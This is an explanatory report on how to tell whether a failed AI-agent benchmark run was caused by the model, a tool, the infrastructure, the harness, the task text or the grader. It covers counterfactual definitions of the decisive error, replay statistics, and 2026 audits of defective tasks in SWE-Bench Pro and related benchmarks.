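# Deciding Whether a Tool, the Environment or the Model Caused an AI Agent's Failure

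## What happens in an agent's run and where a fault can lie

A language-model agent is a program that carries out a task by letting a large language model choose actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email. The program passes the result of each action back to the model until the task is finished. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks, each graded pass or fail. A fail may come from a bad choice by the model, a broken tool, a crashed server, a badly worded task or a faulty test, and the score is the same in every case. Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step that caused a failed run.

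### The loop

Most agents run on a simple loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex first assembles a prompt, the text that the model will receive, from general instructions, a list of the available tools, a note on the current folder and what the agent may touch, and finally the user's request. The model then produces either a final message to the user or a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and its arguments. In Bolin's example, the call names a tool called `shell` and gives it the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file. The model cannot run anything itself, so the surrounding software runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole text back to the model. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times for one request, until the model produces a message instead of a tool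 call.

During a run, the model has only the text in its prompt to go on. For each tool, that text includes a name, a description and a list of parameters, and later the results of any calls. The model can only infer from those results whether the tool works as described. The prompt also has a maximum length, called the context window. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, and the model can't use any detail lost from that version in its next decision.

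The harness is the software around the model. It runs the model in a loop, passes on its tool calls and enforces limits. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a view common among engineers, that an agent is a model plus a harness. According to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, the model proposes the next step, while the harness determines what the model sees, what it can do and how the software catches errors. The harness may also hold a permission list, which sets which actions go through automatically, which need a person's approval and which are off limits. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) includes this list among the harness's eight components. The environment is everything outside the harness that the agent acts on but does not control, including tools, servers,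 files and websites. In some benchmarks it also includes a simulated user, a second model that plays the customer.

The full record of one run, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and what came back, is called the trajectory (other authors write "trace" or "transcript"). Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, list what each step contains: the model's reasoning, the action it proposes, the action that actually took place, and the observation that returned. Conventional programs often stop with an error at the point where they break, but agents tend to carry on. In an example from Huo and colleagues, a wrong decision at step 7 may become visible only at step 50, after many other decisions have built on it. Reading a trajectory takes a person a long time, so some developers give it to a judge, another language model that reads it and gives a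 verdict.

### The grade

After the run, a grader marks it as a success or a failure. The grader may be a set of tests, a script or another model. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript, which may end with the agent's message "Your flight has been booked", from the outcome, which is whether a reservation exists in the database. WorkBench, a benchmark of 690 office tasks, grades the outcome. It gives the agent a calendar, an inbox, a customer list and two other databases, and the grader compares their final state with the correct one (Styles and Miller, 2026, *WorkBench Revisited*). The agent may take any path and may recover from its own mistakes.

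Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, put this into notation. A task consists of a request *q*, a starting state *s*₀, a set of tools *A* and an expected outcome *o*\*. A run produces a trajectory τ, which the evaluator *E* scores as *y* = *E*(τ), with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. They also define *H*(τ), the judgment of experts who have read the whole trajectory. The benchmark is right about a run when *E*(τ) = *H*(τ). *H* covers only whether the task succeeded, so both values can correctly be 0 for a run in which the agent did everything it could but a server failed.

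### Six places for a fault

A fault can enter at the model's decision, a tool, the infrastructure, the harness, the text of the task or the grader.

A model error is a decision by the agent that was wrong given the information it had. One WorkBench request is to book a meeting with Dmitri if he has overdue tasks. All his tasks with past due dates were complete, and two more were due that day, so they were not yet overdue. The right action was to do nothing. In the failure that Styles and Miller describe, the model booked the meeting even though the run contained all the facts it needed.

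A tool fault occurs when a tool does not do what its description says. The fault is loud if the tool returns an error and silent if it returns a plausible wrong result. WorkBench originally had a search tool for its project board that returned at most five tasks per query, and some requests told the agent to assign work to the person with the fewest tasks. The board holds 300 tasks and no other tool listed the people, so no agent could do the count. Styles and Miller raised that tool's cap to 200 and wrote the result limits into the tools' descriptions. Agents previously had to discover these limits by trial. The other search tools still return at most five results. If an agent now gets five calendar events and treats them as the full list, that is a model error, because the description states the limit. The same search tool behaviour can therefore be a tool fault or lead to a model error,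 depending on what information the agent had.

Infrastructure faults are failures in the systems that support a run, such as a crashed server, a process killed for using too much memory, or a lost request. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes one in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks in which each run takes place in a container, an isolated compartment with its own share of memory. Anthropic's engineers had set each container's hard memory limit equal to its guaranteed share. A momentary spike in memory use could therefore make the system kill a container whose run would otherwise have succeeded, and the run counted as a failure.

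The boundary of this category is unclear. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a Bayesian network, a kind of probability model, and some models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any solution code. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay well below the limit. It is hard to say whether the memory limit or the choice of packages is at fault. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since recalibrated the time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0 by first running the tasks with generous limits.

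The harness can fail while the model and the servers work normally. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, usually keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made past edits. In March 2026, the company shipped a change meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a bug made the harness clear it on every later turn as well. Users reported that the agent was forgetful, repeated itself and picked odd tools, which would have looked like a model fault to someone judging from the behaviour alone.

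Errors in the task's text and errors in the grader are both task defects, meaning errors in the task, its tests or its set-up that make the grade disagree with the quality of the work. The tests for `query-optimize`, a Terminal-Bench task, required the database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. An agent could therefore follow every instruction and still fail because it had altered the file. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the task was repaired by adding the restriction to the instructions. WorkBench had a more obvious defect, a template that always displayed "more than" even when the answer key was computed for "less than".

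Graders can be too strict, like the one Anthropic mentions that penalised an answer of 96.12 because it expected 96.124991 and further digits. They can also fail to run. TAU-bench Airline, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent changes flight reservations for a simulated customer, computes a reward only when the conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent calls a terminating tool, such as a transfer to a human colleague, or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) examined a public leaderboard whose general-purpose agent ran its own loop, sent one closing message and exited. The customer usually did not reply with the stop signal, and in those runs the benchmark did not check the database and the leaderboard stored a reward of zero.

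The same grader could also alter the recorded trajectory. To find the correct end state, it replayed the reference solution through the same function that had executed the agent's actions, and both sets of actions ended up in one list. The leaderboard saved that list as the agent's trajectory, so the record could include steps the agent never took.

These six places sort faults by the component that someone would have to fix. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) instead groups the failures in 27 papers mostly by what the agent was doing at the time, such as calling tools, planning or coordinating with other agents, with a single group for measurement problems. That grouping suits a study of what models are bad at, but it is less useful to someone deciding which part to repair after one failed run.

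Faults can also combine in a single run. Chen and colleagues analyze a run on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, where the agent had to request a payment of $54. The model made the first mistake by omitting the recipient's email address, which the app's documentation listed as a required field. The harness then suppressed the resulting error, recorded the step as a success and let the agent declare the task complete. If the agent had seen the error, it might have corrected its request. Chen and colleagues repair the harness, which is reasonable, though the omission came first. Deciding which of the two faults caused the failure requires a formal definition of cause.

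### Twenty filters

In a simple example, an agent must order 20 filters if the total is at most $300. The true price is $14.00 each, so the total is $280 and the agent should place the order. The agent calls the price tool, which returns $41.00 with no error message. The agent calculates a total of $820, reports that it is over the limit and ends the run without ordering. The grader checks for an order of 20 filters, finds none and records a failure.

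The run has two versions. In the invoice version, the agent has earlier read an invoice that lists the filter at $14.00, so the trajectory contains two prices for the same item, one almost three times the other. In the no-invoice version, nothing in the run contradicts the tool.

The tool has the same fault in both versions, and it reports no error. The task text is clear, and the grader is right that the user has no filters. In the no-invoice version, the model made no error, since declining was correct at the only price it had. In the invoice version, the agent could have called the tool again or asked the user about the discrepancy, but it did neither. The score is zero in both versions, and it would also be zero if the tool had returned $14.00 and the agent had multiplied wrongly.

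Four kinds of people need to know which of these happened. The developer needs to know what to repair, because a better prompt or a larger model will not stop the price tool returning $41.00. Chen and colleagues add that changing the harness is often more practical than changing the model, which is expensive to retrain. The evaluator, who reports a score, must decide whether the run is evidence about the agent at all. The trainer turns the outcome into a reward, a number that reinforcement learning uses to make the decisions behind high-scoring runs more likely and those behind low-scoring runs less likely. A reward of zero for the no-invoice run would train the model away from a sound refusal. The user relies on the agent's stated confidence, which is calibrated if it matches the observed rate of success. If the agent reports 90% confidence, the user needs to know whether the remaining 10%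 covers only the agent's own mistakes or broken price tools too.

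## What it means to say that one fault caused the failure

In the AppWorld run, the model and the harness were both at fault. To decide which fault caused a failure, much of the research uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They study multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents work as a team and one agent acts at each step, and they try to identify the agent and the step responsible for a failed run. They call that step the decisive error, "the earliest mistake whose correction would change failure into success". This is the ordinary counterfactual idea that a mistake caused the failure if the run would have succeeded without it.

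### The decisive error

For a failed run τ, take the agent *i* that acted at step *t* and replace its action with a correct one. Let the later steps follow correctly from there, and call the resulting run τ(*i*, *t*). With *E* as the evaluator's score, the definition is:

Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 if *E*(τ) = 0 and *E*(τ(*i*, *t*)) = 1, and otherwise 0

*C*(τ) = { (*i*, *t*) : Δ(*i*, *t*) = 1 }

(*i*\*, *t*\*) = the pair in *C*(τ) with the smallest *t*

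Δ is 1 when the correction turns a failure into a success. *C*(τ) is the set of all agent-step pairs for which that happens, and the decisive error is the earliest of them.

The clause about later steps matters when a run contains more than one error. Suppose a run has unrelated errors at steps 5 and 9, and either one is enough to make it fail. If the rest of the run goes as before, correcting only one error leaves the other to ruin the run, so *C*(τ) would be empty and the failure would have no cause. If the later steps go right once step 5 is corrected, the run succeeds, and step 5 is the decisive error.

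This creates a different problem, because if everything after step *t* goes right, then stepping in at a harmless step 2 also ends in success, and step 2 is earlier than step 5. To rule this out, someone must decide that a step was a mistake before asking what would have happened without it. The annotation guide in *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts a step as an error only when the agent has settled on a flawed direction, so trying out a wrong hypothesis doesn't count.

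Choosing the earliest step is also a convention. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) follow it in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* and show why it is hard to apply. In one of their examples, a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page, and the agent's later attempts to recover also go wrong and look worse than the click that led to them. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer through its screen, instead has annotators mark the first step where the failure becomes visible. In the run that Huo and colleagues describe, a wrong decision at step 7 shows up at step 50, so the two rules would give answers 43 steps apart.

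### The filter order under the definition

In the filter example, the larger problem is that the agent gets the blame for a decision that was sound on the evidence it had. In the no-invoice version, the agent declines to order because it relies on the tool's wrong price. If we replace the refusal with an order for 20 filters, the grader finds the order and passes the run, so Δ is 1 for that step. The agent's only earlier action was to look up the price, which was reasonable, so the refusal is the decisive error.

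The invoice version gives the same result. Both runs get the same label, even though the agent had reason to doubt the price in only one of them, and a trainer needs to know about that difference.

Two features of the definition produce this. Only an agent's action can change, which rules out the case where the tool returns $14.00. The corrected action can also use the true price, because it isn't limited to what the agent could have known. An all-knowing agent can work around almost any tool fault. If a search tool finds nothing, the agent can go straight to the right page, and if a calculator is wrong, it can write down the right number. The workaround fails only when the goal depends on the broken tool, for example when the ordering tool is down and there is no other way to order. Then *C*(τ) is empty and there is no agent to name. Zhang and colleagues don't allow that answer in their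 prompt for a model judge. They instruct the judge to "decide one single agent in your mind" if no agent makes an obvious mistake.

Some later methods are one-sided in the same way. *CausalFlow* (2026) gives each step a responsibility score by changing the step and running the rest again. The changes correct errors in the model's reasoning or adjust its choice of tool or the arguments of a tool call, but they do not alter what the tool returned.

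The definition makes more sense in its original setting, a team of agents, where a wrong fact often reaches one agent as another agent's message, and that message is an action that someone can correct. Knowing where a different action would have saved a run is also useful, even if the agent was blameless, because a developer can add a check there. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for models that diagnose failed runs, takes this practical view. It gives a diagnosis a high score if the proposed replacement action makes the run succeed, and it notes that the replaced step need not be the earliest cause of the failure. The benchmark deletes free text from the replacement action so that the diagnosing model can't give the agent a hint, but the model can still pick an action that the agent had no reason to take. Such a diagnosis can show where to make a repair, but it is a poor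 basis for deciding which decisions to train away.

### Changing the tool's output as well

The following extension is this report's own, although parts of it have precedents. It adds a second intervention, which changes what the tool returned, and limits the corrected actions to ones the agent could have justified.

The tool fix replaces the tool's output with a sound one, which is what the tool would have returned to the same call if it had worked as described. If the agent asked for the price of the wrong product, the sound output is still the price of the wrong product. If a tool's description limits it to five results, as the descriptions of WorkBench's search tools now do, a list of five is already sound.

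For the agent fix, replace the agent's action with one that its information justified. Let *h* be everything the agent had seen when it acted. One way to define the justified actions is:

*J*(*h*) = { *a* : P(success | *h*, *a*) ≥ P(success | *h*, *b*) for every available action *b* }

The probability covers all the situations that would have looked the same to the agent. In the filter example, let *q* be the probability that the true price is $15 or less (so that 20 filters fit the limit), given what the agent has seen. Ordering is right with probability *q* and declining with probability 1 − *q*. If there is no invoice and the tool returns $41.00, *q* might be 2%, so declining is justified. If there is also an invoice at $14.00, *q* might be 50%, and asking the user about the discrepancy is better than either ordering or declining. These numbers are invented, and in a real run someone would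 have to estimate them.

In a close parallel from reinforcement learning, *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores an agent's actions by their expected result over everything the environment might return. A good action keeps its score even when the tool happens to return something bad.

After either fix, the same agent carries on by itself, and nobody corrects its later steps. The two fixes have four possible results:

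| Tool fix alone | Agent fix alone | Likely cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Fails | Tool fault | No invoice: at $14.00 the agent orders, and at $41.00 no justified action leads to an order |
| Fails | Works | Model error | The tool returned $14.00 and the agent multiplied wrongly |
| Works | Works | A tool fault that the agent could have caught | Invoice: a sound price is enough, and so is asking the user |
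| Fails | Fails | Two separate faults, or a cause elsewhere | The tool returned $41.00 and the agent also wrote down the limit as $200 |

In the last example, fixing only the tool brings the total down to $280, which is still above the wrong limit. Fixing only the agent restores the $300 limit, but the total is still $820. The run produces an order only when both are fixed. If a run fails even with both fixes, the next places to look are the task, the grader and the infrastructure.

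When fixing either of two faults would have prevented a failure, giving each fault the full blame counts the failure twice. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) handles a similar case with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The method averages the effect of each step over every combination of the other steps being kept or redone. In a small artificial model that failed only if two steps both went wrong, those steps got 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, uninvolved step got about zero. The same arithmetic could split blame between a tool and an agent. But a trainer can't decide from a half share whether to penalise the agent, because that depends on whether the agent should have noticed the discrepancy.

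Shah's tool is also the clearest precedent for the two-sided test, because it has separate operations for replacing an agent's action and replacing a tool's result. Shah has tested it only on artificial models with known causes. *DeFA* (2026) uses a condition similar to the limit on corrected actions, in which a language model assesses whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. This condition is weaker than the limit if "feasible" just means possible, since ordering the filters at $41.00 would then count as feasible.

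Replacing a tool's output is simple if the tool only reads, like the price lookup, but needs more care if the tool changes something. If a payment tool charges a customer twice, editing the message the agent sees leaves the second charge in place. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, warn against pairing a repaired history with a damaged world in this way. Measuring the full effect of such a fault requires restarting from before it happened or repairing both the history and the world.

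Even when fixing the environment makes the agent succeed, the agent may still have caused the failure. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which a coding agent works on several bugs in the same repository. Success per bug was 58.9% when the benchmark reset the repository to a correct state and 36.5% when the agent inherited the repository's existing state. If the agent's own earlier edits produced that existing state, the test has to be run from the step where the agent made them.

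### Why one re-run proves little

The definition describes a hypothetical run, which people can either reason about or carry out. According to *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the labels that Zhang and colleagues published rest on expert judgment, without any replay. Carrying out the run means restoring the original run to step *t*, making the change and letting the agent continue. The result varies because the model can choose differently each time. Shah notes that this happens on hosted models even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness.

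Suppose that a failed task succeeds in 40% of plain re-runs and 70% of re-runs with a repair. If someone applies the repair once and the run succeeds, it had a 40% chance of succeeding without the repair. Someone who initially thought the repair was equally likely to have this effect or no effect should now put the probability that the effect is real at 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 64%.

With 20 runs of each kind that come out at exactly these rates, the difference is 30 points. Its 95% margin of error is:

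1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 20 + 0.7 × 0.3 / 20) = 1.96 × 0.15 ≈ 0.29

So the repair helps by 30 points, plus or minus about 29, which is only just distinguishable from no effect. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 173 runs of each kind to test one suspected step in one failed run.

Trying several repairs and keeping the best makes it more likely that a step is blamed by chance. *CausalFlow* gives a step a score of 1 if at least one of its proposed corrections turns the failure into a success. If plain re-runs succeed 40% of the time, five corrections that have no effect would still give the step a score of 1 about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵).

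Plain re-runs can succeed much less than 40% of the time. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures from three multi-agent frameworks, mostly on web tasks, and ran them again at temperature 0. A plain re-run reproduced the same failure 67.97% of the time. They also tried three ways of retrying the whole task, two of which gave the system feedback on its failed answer. The best of these repaired only 6.90% of the failures within three attempts, so most re-runs that avoided the original failure must have failed in some other way. When the baseline is this low, a success after a repair is much stronger evidence that the repair worked. Luan and colleagues then replayed the recorded model responses and tool results up to a chosen point and made one targeted change there, which repaired 20.15% of the failures.

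Canale and Soulis build the comparison into their score. They restore a failed run to the moment before step *t* and let the agent continue five times from the replacement action *a*′ and five times from its own original action *a*. The second group is a placebo, because it goes through the same restart without any repair. The score is:

causal repair = (share of successes after *a*′) − (share of successes after *a*)

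They also discard failures in which the placebo succeeds more than 20% of the time. In the 62 failures they kept, it succeeded 3.5% of the time on average. Discarding the others makes five runs more informative, but it limits the benchmark to failures in which the placebo rarely succeeds. The difference for any single failure is still coarse, since each run moves it by 20 percentage points.

The placebo also corrects for a false effect that Shah's work helps to explain. Suppose the crucial decision came at step 10 and someone restarts the run from step 2. The agent makes the decision at step 10 again and sometimes gets it right, so step 2 seems to matter even if it was irrelevant. Shah's solution is to pick the latest step at which a new decision still makes a measurable difference. This step is the last chance to save the run, and it differs from the earliest one in Zhang and colleagues'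 definition. With a placebo at step 2, the agent gets another try at step 10 in both groups, so the false effect cancels out.

All of this depends on restoring the run properly. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested restoration in an environment where tool calls fail at random, using a fixed script in place of a model. They saved 24 states and checked that the copies were identical. When they continued from the copies, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states with a 5% tool failure rate, and in 20 of 24 with a 20% rate. The snapshot had left out the position in the random number sequence that decided which calls failed, so the restored runs had different tool failures from the originals. This makes it harder to separate tool faults from model errors. Five copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the problem. Saving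 the random position removed the differences. The final grade never changed, but the script knew the right answer and retried failed calls, and a real agent might have been less robust.

Re-running can also check labels that came from reading. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted two coding agents from intermediate points of 107 failed runs and estimated the chance of success from each point. Four language-model judges had labelled the first mistake in these runs, but for 66% of their labels, the estimated chance of success did not drop at the labelled step. Only 7 of 188 answers named the decisive step. Some of the other labelled steps may still have been mistakes, because a mistake can barely lower the chance of success in a run that is already almost certain to fail.

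### How people label the cause

Zhang and colleagues' dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs on tasks from GAIA and AssistantBench, two benchmarks for general-purpose assistants. Of these, 126 come from teams that a program called CaptainAgent put together, and their logs are 5 to 10 entries long. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a team designed by hand, and the longest of those logs has 130 entries. Each run has labels for the responsible agent and the decisive step, along with a short explanation.

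Three experts spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours labelling the runs, or about 27 minutes per run combined. They were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels. The annotation guide contains criteria for identifying the agent and the step, and instructions to record doubts for a later discussion and vote. The vote gives each run one label but can't supply information missing from the log.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, an agent searched a website and did not find what the task needed. The annotators had to decide whether the agent missed the information, and so was to blame, or the site lacked it, in which case the environment may be to blame. A log of what the agent viewed may not settle this, and the site may have changed since, so the two-sided test would need a saved copy of the site.

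The dataset also treats tools unevenly. Magentic-One's team includes a terminal that runs the code other members write and has no language model of its own. The terminal seems to count as an agent, because the dataset's statistics list up to five agents in a Magentic-One run and the team has five members only if the terminal is included. An annotator could then blame the terminal for a failure but not a website, which is never a member of the team. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026), annotators avoid this problem by recording the source of a failure separately from its type.

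Labelling is hard in other datasets too. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators with experience of debugging such systems reached an agreement of 0.72 on the agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In Luan and colleagues' data, all three annotators chose the same faulty point in 73.88% of runs, and at least two did in 95.90%. *Failure as a Process* (2026) reports higher agreement on its labels for failed command-line runs, between 0.78 and 0.94. But Claude Opus 4.6 drafted those labels before two people checked them, so some of the agreement may come from the shared draft. Annotators agree more easily on whether a run failed. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, pairs of annotators gave the same verdict in 89 to 99% of runs, depending on the agent.

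These disagreements limit how much we can conclude from an accuracy score on Who&When. The best automatic method that Zhang and colleagues tried picked the labelled step in 14.2% of runs, but a method can lose points on a run where the experts themselves were unsure.

Researchers can avoid the labelling by causing the failure on purpose. *ReCast* (2026) describes this approach in Who&When Pro, a successor dataset. Its makers inserted one error into each of a set of successful runs and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. The 18 types of inserted error cover perception, reasoning, planning, action, verification and coordination. These are all things an agent does, so a high score on this dataset doesn't show that a judge can recognise a broken tool.

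## Checking the task, its tests and its tools before blaming the model

A task defect, such as a test for something the instructions never mention, affects every run of the task, so checking the task once takes less work than rediscovering the defect repeatedly in failed runs. Several groups audited well-known benchmarks this way in 2026. Their totals vary widely, largely because they counted different things.

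### The two audits behind SWE-Bench Pro V2

SWE-Bench Pro is a benchmark of coding tasks taken from real software projects. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 code repositories. For each task, the agent gets a written instruction and the repository as it stood before a particular change. The grader runs hidden tests on the agent's set of edits, called a patch. Each task also has a reference patch, a known correct solution. In a valid task, the tests accept any solution that does what the instruction asks and reject all others.

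*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) checked all 731 tasks against that standard. The paper comes from Scale AI, the company behind the original benchmark, and Reflection AI. In two early rounds of repair, engineers revised 387 tasks that an automated check had flagged. The two audits that followed are the most useful for deciding what caused a failure, because one starts from the task and the other from failed runs.

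In the artifact audit, a language-model agent compared each task's instruction with its list of tests and its reference patch, without running any code. It looked for six patterns, including requirements that appear only in the tests, instructions that contradict the tests, instructions that copy part of the solution, and changes that no test covers. A human auditor reviewed the results, and the audit flagged 161 tasks.

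For the failure audit, Dan and colleagues ran four agent set-ups on every task: Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, each in its maker's own harness and in a minimal one called mini-swe-agent. A judge read each failed run's trajectory, patch and grader log, along with the tests, and assigned the failure to the model or the task. It flagged a task if the tests had rejected a patch that fitted a reasonable reading of the instruction. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of which the artifact audit had missed. Some defects only show up when a capable agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. The combined list had 200 tasks, or 27% of the benchmark.

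One such task comes from vuls, a program that scans computers for security holes. The agent has to make it list the applications installed on a Mac. A hidden test supplies an application with unreadable name fields in a folder called Sample.app. Two of the four set-ups fell back on the folder's name, as instructed, and reported "Sample.app". The test accepts only "Sample", because the reference patch removes the .app ending, a step missing from the instruction. The score sheet recorded two failures, but neither was a model error, because "Sample.app" was at least as good an answer as "Sample" given the information the agents had.

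No set-up had solved the task before engineers added the missing rule to the instruction, but all five systems tested afterwards solved it. Dan and colleagues report the same comparison for 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every set-up had failed 18 of these tasks under the old wording, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. Part of that gain may simply reflect that more explicit instructions make tasks easier.

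### How many of the flags were right

Dan and colleagues had 23 software engineers review every flag. This took 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. The engineers recorded whether each claim was correct, partly correct or incorrect, and cited the line of the file that decided it. High-priority flags got a second independent review.

The engineers rejected the flags on 45 of the 200 tasks, a false-alarm rate of 22.5%. In 26 of those 45 cases, the auditor had claimed that the instruction gave away the solution. Another 22 such claims led to a repair or a discarded task, so roughly half of these claims were wrong. Of the 200 tasks, 68 were edited, 43 were unchanged and 89 were discarded. Six of the discarded tasks had no flag that proved correct.

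The engineers' rule for repairs was that the instruction must describe any behaviour a hidden test checks, but not how the reference patch produces it. They never changed a test to match an instruction, since a weaker test would measure something different. When the fault lay in the tests, they usually discarded the task. In one discarded task, the instruction specified that a function takes one type of object, but the test passed it another.

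Each edited instruction then went to a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch and wrote a solution from the new text alone. The edit went into the release only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is a strong check for missing information, because the engineer can't fill a gap from memory. But one success shows only that a competent reader can reach a passing solution from the text, and other competent readers might still choose a different solution. The check also can't catch an instruction that gives too much away, because that makes the engineer's work easier.

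### What the 480 tasks include

A final review extended the edits to the rest of the benchmark. Of the 731 tasks, the team repaired 391 and discarded 89 (66% in total), leaving 642 in the release. The table below counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Defect | Repaired | Discarded | Effect on the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction doesn't mention | 119 | 22 | Correct work can fail |
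| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | Correct work can fail |
| Grading set-up or environment decides the result | 228 | 19 | Correct work can fail |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | The task is too easy |
| Tests miss part of the change | 1 | 33 | Incomplete work can pass |
| Miscellaneous | 15 | 6 | No confirmed defect |
| Total | 391 | 89 | |

The total of 480 can include tasks that never failed a correct patch. Of the 228 repairs to the grading set-up or environment, 223 changed only grading files, such as the script that selects which tests to run. Many of these edits applied one change to a whole group of tasks. For example, the grader for four repositories used to run every test in the repository and now runs only the relevant package's tests, which can prevent a crash or a timeout.

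A stricter count excludes those 223 tasks, along with the 56 whose defects make a pass easier and the 21 miscellaneous ones. That leaves 180 tasks, about a quarter of the benchmark, with a defect that could cause correct work to fail. Even in this group, most of the repairs to unstated requirements came from the final review, not from a confirmed flag. The most direct evidence comes from the failure audit, where the judge could see an actual rejected patch. It flagged 54 tasks.

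Some grading faults did cause many failures. The old grader applied the hidden tests on top of the agent's edited files, which failed if the agent had edited a data file that the tests replace. In one task, every correct patch had to edit such a file. Opus 5 and another model, GLM-5.3, lost 44 runs to this problem and none under the repaired grader. In other tasks, a test runner started up to 128 parallel processes on small test files and crashed, reporting that no tests had run. One image lacked a security component that a test needed, so the test runner skipped the test and the grader scored the skip as a failure. An agent can't prevent these faults, and a person reading only its patch would find nothing wrong.

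### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI had audited the same 731 tasks in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. In one review, agents flagged problems and a person decided which tasks were broken, marking 200 (27%). Software engineers marked 249 (34%). The two reviews agreed 74% of the time, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken overall.

The number 200 also appears in the audit by Dan and colleagues, but this is a coincidence. OpenAI looked at the benchmark as published, while Dan and colleagues ran their last two audits after earlier rounds of repair. Similar totals also don't mean that the auditors picked the same tasks. Two random lists of 200 and 249 tasks would already agree on about 57% of the 731 tasks, largely because many tasks would be on neither list. An agreement of 74% is better than that, but careful reviewers still differ on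 many tasks.

In February 2026, OpenAI published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The benchmark has 500 coding tasks that human reviewers had already screened. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, and it stopped using the benchmark for its own evaluations.

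### A rubric for separating agent error from task issues

Auditors need a rule for deciding what counts as the task's fault. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) wrote one and gave it to an auditing agent. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could open and search each task's files. The rule's central question is whether a competent developer, reading only the prompt, could reliably produce a solution that passes.

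Under this rubric, a failure is agent error if the prompt clearly contains the requirement and the agent misreads, ignores or forgets it. Ordinary implementation mistakes also count, as does running out of time because of an inefficient strategy or failing to use a standard technique. A failure is a task issue if the agent would have to guess something that is missing from the prompt, the supplied files and standard knowledge of the field. It is also a task issue if two competent developers could reasonably disagree about the request and the tests accept only one reading.

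Unfinished work is harder to classify. The agent may have lacked the skill to finish, or the missing part may be something that only the tests require, such as a helper function with a particular name. The rubric therefore has the auditor check whether the prompt asked for the missing part before blaming the agent.

To judge severity, the auditor imagines giving the prompt to five experienced developers who can't see the tests. A score of 0 means any failure comes from the agent's own mistakes or lack of skill, even on a clear but very hard task. A score of 1 means developers could work out what the prompt leaves unclear with deliberate effort, although some would choose another reasonable reading and fail. A score of 2 means expertise can't make up for the missing or misleading information.

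Wang and colleagues audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks this way, without looking at any runs. They found a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The share with major issues ranged from 13.2% for mathematics, where most answers are numbers, to 42.2% for safety and alignment. The audit cost about $0.60 per task. On SWE-Bench Pro, the auditor found major issues in 85 tasks and minor ones in another 142. Together these tasks make up 31% of the benchmark, close to OpenAI's estimate, but those with major issues make up only 12%.

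Experts checked a sample of 56 major findings by hand. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%, so 9% to 27% were false alarms, depending on whether partly confirmed findings are counted as false alarms. Of the 30 minor findings they checked, they fully confirmed 63% and at least partly confirmed 83%. These samples came from 12 widely used benchmarks, so they do not support the much higher defect rates in the safety and medical benchmarks.

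Access to recorded runs, including agents' trajectories and test results, seems to help the auditor. On SWE-bench Verified, reviewers fully confirmed 23 of the 25 sampled findings from an audit with this access. Across the eight benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both with and without runs, the audits without runs caught on average only 53% of the major issues found with them. Similarly, only 15 of the 54 tasks from Dan and colleagues' failure audit had also come up in their artifact audit.

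### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 repairs

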